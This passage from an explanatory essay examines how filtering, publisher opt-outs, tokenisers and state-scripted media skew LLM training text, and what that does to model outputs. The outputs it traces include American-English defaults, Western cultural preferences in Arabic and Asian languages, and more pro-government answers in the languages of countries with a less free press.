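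The next step is the quality filter, usually a classifier trained on text assumed to be good. For its corpus Pile-CC, the research group EleutherAI trained one on pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. The classifier rated a web page's quality by its similarity to those pages, and the developers set the cut-off according to how much text they needed. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues tested a filter of the kind used for GPT-3 on American high-school newspapers and found that it favoured papers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Ziems and colleagues cite this work as evidence that developers' values can enter a model through the way they define quality.

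Some newer filters are trained on a language model's ratings. For FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational English, a language model rated half a million passages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A smaller program learned to predict those ratings and then scored FineWeb, a much larger corpus drawn from Common Crawl. FineWeb-Edu keeps only the passages that scored at least 3, which contain roughly 9% of FineWeb's tokens. One paper in Common Crawl's conference report found that rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia changed the filter's decision for about 7% of them. That share is small, but it could matter a lot when the filter keeps so little text.

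Deduplication removes repeated pages or passages. It can reduce the weight of text that many sites reprint, including articles from state news agencies, but a search for exact copies misses versions that an editor has slightly changed.

### How unequal losses add up

A filter changes a group's share of a corpus only if it removes that group's text at a different rate from everyone else's. Take a million documents, of which 100,000 come from one group, and suppose the filters keep the following proportions. (The numbers are invented.)

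| Step | Kept: group | Kept: others | Group's documents | Others' documents | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10.0% |
| Language identification | 80% | 95% | 80,000 | 855,000 | 8.6% |
| Blocklist | 70% | 95% | 56,000 | 812,250 | 6.4% |
| Quality filter | 10% | 20% | 5,600 | 162,450 | 3.3% |
| Deduplication | 80% | 80% | 4,480 | 129,960 | 3.3% |

The group's share falls by two-thirds, although no single filter cuts it by more than about half. Deduplication leaves the share unchanged because it removes the same proportion of documents from every group. The group still loses another 1,120 documents at that step, which matters if a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a subject.

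### African American Language in 12 corpora

The most detailed evidence on unequal losses concerns African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans and some other people use. In this variety, "he at home" can mean "he is at home". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched for it in 12 public, mostly English corpora, using samples of the four largest. They used a classifier that earlier researchers had developed on Twitter posts to estimate which documents were in the variety.

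| Share of documents labelled African American Language | Corpora |
|---|---|
| 0.18% | RedPajama-v2 |
| 0.12% | Dolma, RefinedWeb |
| 0.11% | C4 without its blocklist |
| 0.08% | The Pile |
| 0.07% | C4 |
| 0.03% | FineWeb, OpenWebText, Dolmino-mix |
| 0.02% | Olmo-mix |
| 0.01% | DCLM-Baseline |
| 0.007% | RedPajama |
| 0.0009% | FineWeb-Edu |

RedPajama-v2, which had little filtering, has about 1,800 such documents per million, and FineWeb-Edu has nine, but the two corpora differ in more than their filters. FineWeb is a better comparison because FineWeb-Edu is a subset of it, and the share of such documents is about thirty times lower in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb.

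Deas and colleagues examined the effect of a single filter by comparing C4 with and without its blocklist. The blocklist reduced the whole corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, but it reduced documents labelled as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. The mix of linguistic features in those documents also changed. Dropping "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the feature that the researchers' software detected most often before filtering, but it was much less prominent afterwards.

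The labels are the weak point of the study. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts from C4. They found features of the variety in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those above 90%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and names of musicians, such as Lil Wayne. Weighted by the number of documents in each band, these results suggest that about 42% of the labels at or above 50% were right. The true shares may therefore be smaller than the table suggests, unless the classifier also missed many genuine texts.

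This affects the study's best-known result. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 texts that the classifier had labelled as African American Language and as White Mainstream English, the variety common on sites such as Wikipedia. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American Language texts lower scores on average. But the researchers chose texts to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 80%, the range in which annotators confirmed less than a third of the C4 sample. If the RedPajama-v2 texts were similar, some filters may have been correctly rejecting lists of search terms. The test also compared average scores, so it can't show how many documents each filter would delete.

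A second test used more reliable examples: transcribed conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the conversations, the closest of the three to everyday speech. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test didn't include White Mainstream English for comparison, and few such transcripts exist online for crawlers to find. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

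Much of the African American Language that remains in C4 represents the variety badly. About 12% of the documents labelled as African American Language shared substantial wording with hip-hop lyrics. Annotators found features of the variety in some texts, but judged 51% of those texts unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these seemed machine-generated, and others came from company accounts imitating Black speech to sell products. Letting more of this text through the filter would increase the variety's share of the data but would not teach a model much about how its speakers talk.

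### The case for filtering

Nobody proposes to train models on the raw crawl. Whole networks of sites exist only to trap visitors in advertising, and Common Crawl's director told Baack that these networks could fill most of a crawl with "junk pages trying to sell you blenders". Filters also protect the groups whose writing they sometimes delete. In *Data Caricatures*, the blocklist removed many texts that annotators considered inappropriate or stereotyped. The annotators still judged 28.9% of the remaining texts inappropriate for a model to produce and 24.5% stereotyped, although they often disagreed with each other on both questions.

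Filtering also improves test results. When Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu in 2024, it found that models trained on the corpus beat those trained on any other openly available web corpus on several tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU. This is good evidence that the filter selects useful text, but weaker evidence that the deleted text was useless, because MMLU consists of exam questions and a filter that prefers educational prose will help a model with exams. Another popular test, HellaSwag, draws on descriptive video captions. Filtering could remove every example of everyday African American speech, or of a polite email from Lagos, without lowering a model's score on either test.

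Some of the gain may come from leaked test questions rather than learning. The developers of Gaperon, a set of open English and French models, found that quality filters systematically rate samples from benchmark tests among the best text, according to Common Crawl's conference report. Such a filter keeps copies of test questions found on the web while discarding most other pages, so the model is more likely to have seen the answers. Developers who choose a filter by its MMLU score can therefore end up with the one that lets through the most test questions.

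### Publishers that block crawlers

Website owners also keep some text out of training data. A site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Obeying it is voluntary, but Common Crawl does. After OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler, GPTBot, would respect robots.txt, many publishers used the file to block it.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected these files from the million most visited websites in 2025. They found that 10.6% blocked GPTBot completely and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. About a quarter of the top thousand sites blocked GPTBot. Among 3,668 news outlets, 34.2% did, and the share varied widely with the outlets' ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses political leaning and accuracy.

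| Rating of news outlet | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| Low factual accuracy | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

If developers obey these files and do nothing else, their news data will shift towards partisan and unreliable outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the share of tokens from outlets with high accuracy ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Strongly partisan content rose from 19.3% to 24.8% on the right and from 18.9% to 22.4% on the left. These partisan figures probably cover only sources with a political rating, since partisan news can't make up almost half of all FineWeb text.

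The direction of the change fits the pattern of blocking, but two releases five years apart aren't enough to establish the cause. Blocks aimed at AI crawlers only began to spread in 2023, and the sudden dip in British, Brazilian and Australian pages that year shows how much the archive can change for other reasons.

The effect on general knowledge seems small so far. The share of FineWeb's tokens that met FineWeb-Edu's standard rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Common Crawl's overview also cites a 2025 paper in which obeying publishers' opt-outs barely reduced models' general knowledge. Neither result covers recent news or local reporting, where a missing newspaper may have no substitute. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 also came from sites that now block Common Crawl, so older crawls still supply material that newer ones can't.

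Some publishers, including *The Wall Street Journal*, *Bild* and *Le Monde*, allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but block others. OpenAI can therefore train on reporting that is missing from new public crawls, while a university or small company that relies on those crawls cannot.

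## How does an imbalance in the text become an imbalance in the answers?

If a model's training text contains more American writing than British, the model learns to give "color" a higher probability than "colour" and so writes it more often. Frequency explains much of how a skew in the text reaches the answers, but not all of it. A place name that is also an ordinary word can confuse a model even if it appears millions of times in Arabic text. A model can also fail to give a fact when asked in Persian, even though the fact is common in English text.

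The fullest attempt to trace one imbalance from training text to output concerns American and British English. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 matched pairs of words, of which 1,538 differ in spelling, like "color" and "colour", and 275 in vocabulary, like "elevator" and "lift".

### American words in the training text

The researchers counted the American and British forms in each pair in six public pretraining corpora, then averaged the American share across pairs. For spelling, that share ranged from 72.9% in Wikipedia to 86.8% in BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. For vocabulary, it ranged from 61.4% in Wikipedia to 75.0% in BookCorpus. The vocabulary figures probably understate the American lead, because Americans also use "lift" as a verb and "flat" as an adjective, and a simple word count includes those uses in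 the British total.

Post-training data has the same skew. In 21 public datasets of example answers, ratings and safety examples, the researchers found 28.9 million uses of words from their list, and 76.17% were American forms. The American share ranged from 65.3% to 89.7% across the datasets.

Nayeem and Rafiei measure this skew against an even split, which is a questionable standard. Americans outnumber Britons about five to one, so a corpus that matched the two populations would contain about 83% American forms, a higher share than in most of these corpora. The case that American English is overrepresented is stronger when the comparison is with English users worldwide, since schools, courts and newspapers in India, Nigeria and Australia largely follow British conventions.

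### How words become tokens

Before training, developers build a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. The usual method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text. Common words end up as one token, while rare words stay split into several.

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. In an invented example, a tokeniser encodes "color" as one token, "jewelry" as two and "program" as one, so its fertility for these American spellings is 4/3, or about 1.33. It encodes "colour" as one token, "jewellery" as three and "programme" as two, so its fertility for the British spellings is 6/3, or 2. When fertility is higher, the model has to predict more tokens to write the same words, and customers who pay by the token pay more for them.

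The real differences are smaller. GPT-4's tokeniser averages 2.73 tokens for American spellings and 2.86 for British ones, a gap of 4.8%. For vocabulary, it averages 2.27 and 2.64, a gap of 16.3%. All nine tokenisers in the study needed more tokens for British vocabulary, by between 12.7% and 18.7%. Eight also needed more for British spellings, while the tokeniser of Velvet, an Italian model, showed no significant difference.

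Frequency may not be the only reason for the spelling gap, because the averages don't adjust for word length. British spellings often have more letters, as in "jewellery" and "programme", so even a tokeniser built from balanced text might cut them into more pieces than American ones.

Developers also copy tokenisers from one another. StableLM 2 comes from a British developer, but its tokeniser splits every word on the list exactly as the tokeniser of GPT-4, an American model, does. The two also assign the same ID numbers to all 100,256 tokens in their shared base vocabulary.

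### The prediction cost of a British spelling

The penalty in the bride example, −log₂ *p*, is a negative log probability, which researchers call the loss and usually calculate with natural logarithms. If a model gives "color" a probability of 60% at some point in a sentence and "colour" 20%, the losses are −ln 0.6 = 0.51 and −ln 0.2 = 1.61, a difference of 1.10. If the sentence has seven tokens and the other six have the same loss either way, the average loss per token is 0.16 higher with the British spelling.

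Nayeem and Rafiei put their spelling pairs into plain sentences such as "The word is colour" and compared the probabilities that ten model checkpoints (saved versions of a model) assigned to the two sentences in each pair. The checkpoints came from five model families, one from before post-training and one from after in each. Extra tokens could distort the result, so the main test kept only pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens.

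On average, the British sentence had a higher loss (negative log-probability per token) than the American version in all ten checkpoints. The gap ranged from 0.189 in the base version of Llama to 0.420 in the post-trained version of Falcon3. If the logarithms are natural and the sentence has seven tokens, the American version is about four times as probable as the British one in Llama and 19 times as probable in Falcon3. The gap was wider after post-training in every family, and in StableLM it nearly doubled, from 0.210 to 0.400.

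In every checkpoint, the British version scored worse than the American one in all of the sentence pairs (at least 1,008). Such a uniform result calls for caution. American writers often use "dialogue" and "catalogue" too, and the study found words of that type fairly balanced in the corpora, so a few exceptions would not be surprising. The selection of pairs for this test may have removed such words. The direction of the result is believable, but ordinary prose would probably give a less uniform result.

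### American answers by default

In the last step, the researchers asked ten models to answer 300 search-engine questions and 300 Reddit questions in about 50 words each, once in "English" and once in "British English". They removed any question that contained a word from their list, so that the question's spelling could not influence the spelling of the answer. A program called DiAlign then labelled each answer American or British by comparing its short phrases with those in American and British books. The table shows the share of answers to the search-engine questions that DiAlign labelled American for seven of the models.

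| Model | Developer's country | Asked for English | Asked for British English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 79.0% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 74.7% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 74.7% | 41.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | France | 73.7% | 48.0% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | United Kingdom | 74.0% | 69.7% |
| Velvet 2B | Italy | 72.9% | 69.3% |
| Falcon3 7B | United Arab Emirates | 73.7% | 66.0% |

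The default to American English hardly varies with the developer's country, and the British developer's model uses it as much as the rest. The models differ much more in how they respond when asked for British English. StableLM, Velvet and Falcon3 changed least, but they are also the smallest of the ten, so this is probably because they are weaker at following instructions rather than because of where they were developed.

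Some of the answers labelled American in the last column may be mislabelled. In a test on news articles, DiAlign was right 93% of the time, but it labelled about one BBC passage in ten as American. It also has to label each answer British or American, even when the answer contains little distinctively British wording. The drop from one column to the next is more trustworthy than either figure alone, because the same program labelled both sets of answers.

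The researchers changed only the prompt between the two sets, so the prompt caused the change in the answers. The link between training text and answers is still only a correlation. American forms have the advantage in the public corpora, the tokenisers, the probabilities and the output, but the researchers didn't retrain a model on an altered corpus. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training text, so the model may have learned from a different mix from the one in the public corpora. Nayeem and Rafiei also say their comparison of checkpoints can't isolate the effect of post-training. Frequency is still the most likely cause, since pretraining rewards a model for matching the proportions in its text.

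### Training one model on six mixes of text

A stronger test of cause changes only the training text. Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) did this for stereotypes in Indonesia in *IndoBias*. They trained a small model, IndoBERT, from scratch for 500,000 steps on each of six mixes of text. Three mixes used a single Indonesian source: web pages from Common Crawl, Wikipedia, or articles from the news site Liputan6. Two others replaced a fifth of the Indonesian text with Javanese and Sundanese, the country's two major local languages, and the last replaced two-fifths.

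The test has 544 pairs of sentences. In one pair, the stereotyped sentence describes Sundanese people as friendly and the other describes them as stiff. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall leaning. The model scored 58.5% when trained on web text, 55.5% when trained on Wikipedia and 54.6% when trained on news.

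Hanif and colleagues attribute the difference to web text being unfiltered. They may be right, but the gap between web text and news is only 21 of the 544 pairs, and with a single training run per mix, chance could account for much of it. A score near 50% can also result from a lack of relevant training text. A model trained on almost no text about the character of Sundanese people has no basis for favouring either sentence, and encyclopedias and news reports may seldom discuss the subject.

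Adding Javanese and Sundanese text raised the score in almost every language tested. The main exception was the mix with the most local text, which lowered the final score in Indonesian. Text in a local language probably contains its speakers' stereotypes as well as their knowledge, so a developer who adds it to fill a gap in a model's knowledge may also have to deal with new stereotypes.

### Arabic text about the West

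A corpus can be entirely in Arabic and still contain a lot of text about Europe and America. The evidence comes from CAMeL, an early test that Naous, Ryan and colleagues used on 16 models of the time in *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023). They collected Arabic Twitter posts in which only an Arab name, dish or place would make sense, and removed that word. They then measured whether each model gave a higher probability to Arab or Western candidates for the gap.

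With 50 candidates from each culture, a sentence allows 2,500 comparisons. If the Western candidate wins 1,000 of them, the score is 40%. A model that accounted for the context would score close to zero, but the models mostly averaged between 40% and 60%. Even models trained only on Arabic text scored high. When completing sentences freely, some models suggested alcohol for a drink after prayers.

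To find out where this came from, Naous and colleagues built simple models that only count sequences of up to four words, one for each of six Arabic corpora. Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western-leaning source, which the researchers attribute to the large part of it that discusses Western subjects. International news and web pages came next, and local news and tweets leaned West the least. The test sentences were also tweets, which gave the tweet corpus an advantage that local news didn't have.

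Developers often treat Wikipedia as some of the best training text. This result suggests that a quality filter favouring similar pages could make an Arabic corpus more Western without changing its language.

### Names with two meanings

A follow-up study suggests that some of the apparent preference for the West has another cause. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) expanded the test to 58,086 items, such as names, dishes and places, in both Arabic and English. They asked models to pick out the item mentioned in a short text.

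In Arabic texts, Llama 3.3 70B found 80.7% of Arab places and 95.6% of Western ones. In English translations of the same texts, it found 98.6% and 99.9%, so the gap shrank from 15 points to about one. Even in Arabic, the model did about equally well on Arab and Western dishes, and slightly better on Arab authors than on Western ones.

Part of the explanation is that Arabic names can also be ordinary words, and Arabic script has no capital letters to mark a name. *Makloube*, a popular dish, also means "flipped", whereas "lasagna" spelled phonetically in Arabic letters can only mean lasagna. Many Arab towns have names with a second meaning too. Among the most frequently mentioned places, models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy when the name had another meaning, while most models got close to 90% when it didn't.

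For these names, more training text does not always mean better performance. Naous and Xu estimated how often each item appears in training text by counting it in a large public web corpus. Models did best on items that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. Accuracy was lower for some items that appeared fewer than ten times, but it also fell for items that appeared more than a million times. Many of these very frequent items were also everyday words. Other languages can add to the confusion, since the Moroccan town of Ouezzane is written like the Persian word for "weight".

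Tokenisation makes the problem worse. Models had more trouble recognising place names that fit into one token than names split into several, especially when the single token was also an ordinary word. This is the opposite of what the American study might suggest. A single token enters the model as the same set of numbers whether it means a town or an adjective, so the model has to use context to tell which is meant. Accuracy on one-token names was also lowest in models with very large Arabic vocabularies, although those models differ in other ways too.

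More Arabic text should therefore help with rare dishes and names, but it may do little for a town whose name is also a common word.

### When the prompt leaves the country open

When a question is ambiguous, the model also has to infer which country the user means. In principle, the probability of an answer is then the average of its probabilities for each country, weighted by how likely the question is to concern that country.

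Suppose someone asks which number to call in an emergency, and similar passages in the training text are 60% American, 30% British and 10% Indian. The answer 911 then has a probability of 60%. Now suppose the user mentions "my flat", a phrase found in 2% of the American passages and 40% of the British and Indian ones. Multiplying gives 1.2% for America, 12% for Britain and 4% for India. As shares of their total, these are 7%, 70% and 23%. One word has moved the likeliest answer from 911 to 999. (The figures are invented.)

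Real models don't always use clues this well. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the Arabic test to nine Asian languages, including Chinese, Korean, Urdu and Gujarati, using four models from Meta, Alibaba, Cohere and Google. Some of the test sentences fit only a local item, such as one about what the writer must try on a trip to Korea, while others fit any item, such as one about what the writer is eating today.

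Even when only a local item made sense, in most cases the models gave the Western candidate a higher probability in 30% to 40% of comparisons. The figure was only slightly higher for sentences that fit any item. If the models had used the clue as in the emergency example, the two figures would have been far apart.

The test compares randomly chosen items, so a famous Western dish can rank above an obscure Korean one even if the model's first choice would be a well-known Korean dish. The result therefore doesn't mean that a third of the models' answers would be Western. The small effect of context is the more important finding.

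The other results from *Camellia* don't all show a preference for the West. When models had to find an item in a longer text, they were generally more accurate with local items than with Western ones, although Llama and Qwen showed the reverse in Vietnamese and Urdu. Llama and Gemma tended to associate Western items with negative feelings. Alibaba's Qwen chose local items most reliably in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The researchers suggest that Qwen had more relevant training text, but they couldn't check because Alibaba has not published it.

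### What carries over between languages

A model doesn't need to learn every fact separately in every language if it represents the same idea similarly in all of them. Researchers look for these shared representations in a model's internal states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. One method converts the numbers from a middle layer directly into words, as if that layer were the last.

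Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, used this method on models as they translated between languages other than English. In Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, the English word often had a high probability in the intermediate layers. The effect was weaker in Aya 23 and weaker still in Apertus, two models with better multilingual abilities. Another method, which compares a model's internal state with typical states for each language, detected less English in the same layers. Whether models appear to "think in English", as is popularly claimed, therefore depends on both the model and the method.

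English-like processing may still be common. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that, in models that write out their reasoning, internal predictions developed in much the same way across 11 languages, broadly in line with English. Signs of this hidden reasoning were weaker in languages with few resources.

This sharing can happen even when English does not dominate the training text. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that shared representations also formed in models trained on other proportions of languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used models that were each trained on a single language. A mathematical rotation could turn one model's internal numbers into another's well enough to transfer facts, such as which city is a country's capital. Text in different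 languages seems to lead models towards similar internal structures even when the models are trained separately.

Similar structures don't guarantee that a model can use a fact in every language. *Skill Issue* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models could not retrieve in one language what they had learned in another, and facts that looked shared were often stored twice. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that searching a model's memory through several languages improved recall in every model tested, so some wrong answers occur because the model fails to retrieve a fact it has learned.

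When a model states a fact in another language, it is hard to tell whether it learned the fact from English text or from text in that language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) addressed this by deleting material about 500 chosen facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton, before training a small model further on Persian. The model had already been trained on 187 billion tokens of English text and code.

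The mildest version deleted only Persian sentences that mentioned both Einstein and Princeton. This left too many hints elsewhere, so the strictest version deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned Einstein. For a control model, the researchers removed a similar amount of text at random but kept the facts, so they could separate the effect of losing those facts from the effect of having less training text.

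The model then chose among five Persian sentences, only one of which was true. The wrong answers had to be plausible, because if the question is where an Iranian poet was born and only one option is an Iranian city, a model can guess correctly from the poet's name. With easy wrong answers, the model appeared to transfer far more knowledge than with plausible ones.

Under the strictest conditions, most of the facts the model had learned in English did not carry over into Persian. The model did little better than chance on facts about people and places from the Persian-speaking world, which are far rarer in the English text. It did moderately well on the most frequently mentioned of these subjects. Frequent mention in English therefore helped a fact carry over, but even well-covered facts often did not.

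This result came from one pair of languages with different scripts and a model with 572 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Claude Fable 5.2's exam scores in Yoruba nearly match its English ones, which suggests that the largest models transfer much more knowledge between languages, at least for subjects that English text covers well. But there may be little to transfer about a village festival in Iran that English writers rarely mention. If a filter or a censor has also removed the festival from the Persian text, the model has almost no text left from which to learn about it.

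## What happens when one institution writes much of the text?

In a single-source corpus, one institution wrote or controlled a large share of the text. A model trained on such a corpus can learn that institution's opinions along with its wording. The clearest evidence comes from China, where the government scripts articles that newspapers print across the country and other websites copy. The source can also be religious, as in the hundreds of small languages where most of the documents that developers find online come from Bible websites.

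*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the most thorough research on this question. Companies rarely disclose their training text, so outsiders can't trace a sentence from a Chinese newspaper to an answer from ChatGPT. The researchers instead ran six studies, each covering part of that path, and they acknowledge that none is decisive alone.

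### Scripted news in Chinese web text

Waight and colleagues searched for state-coordinated media in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl. State-coordinated media is news that a government scripts or selects, wherever it appears. They looked for wording that matched two collections of such news. One held 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

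The researchers looked for matches by comparing the five-word sequences in each pair of documents. If an article has 400 different sequences, a web page has 900 and the two share 120, their similarity is 120 divided by the square root of 400 × 900, or 0.2. The researchers counted pairs scoring 0.2 or more as matches. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of them involved copying and the other 95%, so some of the weaker matches are probably accidental.

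About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text in CulturaX. The rate was close to that average for pages about football or the weather, but it ranged from 3.3% to 24% for pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, depending on the keyword.

The researchers found 41 times as many documents containing state-coordinated text as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is lopsided because it counts state wording wherever it appears but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, it matched 0.13% of the documents. By this fairer measure, state-coordinated text was about 12 times as common.

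Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machinery manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Most of the documents contained official phrases or passages among other material, rather than reprinting whole articles. A developer who removed every known government and news site from the corpus would therefore leave most of these documents in place.

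CulturaX is a public corpus. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may use different text or filter out state media before training, so a match in CulturaX can't show what their models learned from.

### Official phrases that models complete from memory

The second study tested commercial models directly, relying on the fact that models sometimes memorise text they have seen many times. Waight and colleagues picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. Five models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text no more often than these.

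A continuation counted as memorised if changing less than 40% of its characters would turn it into the real ending, so some matches are loose. For example, one official phrase is about countries that want to develop quickly while keeping their independence. A model's version, about countries that want to develop while keeping their distinctive culture, counted as memorised.

The rates also don't mean that models have memorised 3% to 10% of Chinese state media. The researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to know if it had trained on such text. By their measure, the official slogans were less predictable than the ordinary phrases, even though slogans are formulaic and might therefore be easy to guess.

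These results make it likely that the companies' training text contained official wording. They can't show which sources the wording came from, because foreign newspapers and academics also quote Chinese slogans. They also can't show whether it changed the opinions expressed in the models' output.

### Adding scripted news to a model

To test for such a change, Waight and colleagues trained a model further and watched its answers. They used Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each trained on up to 64,000 extra Chinese documents:

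- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by subject, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX, with state-coordinated text removed

Every version was then trained in the same way to follow English instructions. The researchers asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. If the extra documents had made no difference, about half of the new version's answers would have been judged more favourable.

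After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two corpora had a smaller effect in the same direction. Even ordinary Chinese web text made the model's answers more favourable to the government, which could reflect the views of Chinese writers, the effects of censorship or both.

Scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news. Both came from state-controlled media and covered similar events, so the difference probably comes from how the scripted articles present those events. One test question, in Chinese, was whether China is an autocracy. The answer was yes from both the original model and the version trained on 64,000 web pages. After training on unscripted news, the answer was no, with a description of a hybrid system. After training on scripted news, the answer was that China is a democratic country.

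The effect was strongest in Chinese, but answers in other languages, including English, also changed. It was larger in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, than in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with Chinese.

The experiment shows that scripted news can cause this shift, but probably exaggerates its size. The last text in training tends to influence a model most, and the scripted articles came at the end of this model's pretraining. A commercial developer would mix them with trillions of other tokens. The judge also recorded only which answer was more favourable, so a win rate of 80% could come from large changes or slight ones. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1, a later model, but that test had the same limits.

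### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

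The researchers then used language models as judges to compare more systems. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Within each company's pair, the more capable model had the higher percentage.

Several of the models were also more favorable toward Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but not toward Britain or the United States, so a generally more polite tone in Chinese can't explain the pattern.

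A fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites, keeping only those that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The gap between the languages remained, which matters because test questions can be artificial. In a wider sample of political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese, half were for a piece of writing for school or work, such as an essay. Some of the model's slant could therefore end up in text that people publish under their own names.

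Neither study can separate the state's influence from that of ordinary Chinese writers, who may be more sympathetic to their country than people writing about it in English. The English answers could also be unusually critical. Post-training is another possible cause, because developers may have used different examples or ratings in the two languages.

### Thirty-seven countries

If patriotism alone explained this, models should favour every country in its own language, whether or not its press is free. The sixth study tested this in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Iceland. This excludes languages such as Arabic and Spanish, in which many governments and newspapers compete. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared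 the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

In countries where the press was less free, models answered more favourably about the government in the national language than in the other language tested. In the countries with the freest press, answers were about equally favourable in both languages, or slightly more critical in the national one.

Many countries with little press freedom also have little online text, so a model might give vaguer and blander answers in their languages. To test this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern disappeared, which suggests that it concerns each country's own government. They also used Spanish and Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, and the results held up except for Claude Sonnet's with Chinese.

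The comparison is only a correlation across 37 countries, and countries with a free press differ from the others in wealth, education and much else. It is most useful alongside the Llama experiment, which demonstrated a cause on a small scale. Together the studies are strong evidence that state control of the press affects commercial models, but we can't tell from them how much of the gap in any one model is due to that control.

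### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The models in the *Nature* article were old by the time it came out, so the researchers repeated the main tests on newer ones. *Model Audit*, a page on their website, covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All nine gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English about Chinese leaders and institutions. The researchers have not yet published results for the leading models of late 2026.

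The relationship with press freedom also held. Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries, where −1 would put every point exactly on a downward line. According to *Cross-National Audit*, the 38th country is China, which the researchers plotted as a reference point. Including China may have strengthened the correlation a little, because it was already known to show a strong effect.

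Messing also finds that newer models complete official phrases from memory at much higher rates. Part of that increase may come from the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models were instructed to continue the text directly and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. The scoring software looked for the best match anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply had more chances to match. Comparing official and ordinary phrases within each model is more reliable, and the models still completed official phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

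The gap between languages can be misleading when a model is favourable in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro has a fairly small gap on China because its English answers already praise the Chinese political system. It also refused more than a fifth of the questions in that test, and the researchers excluded the refusals from the results.

In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers say they have no evidence that governments set out to influence language models in the past. The scripts were written for newspaper readers. The researchers expect governments to try to influence models in future, if they are not already doing so.

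### Repeated text and missing text

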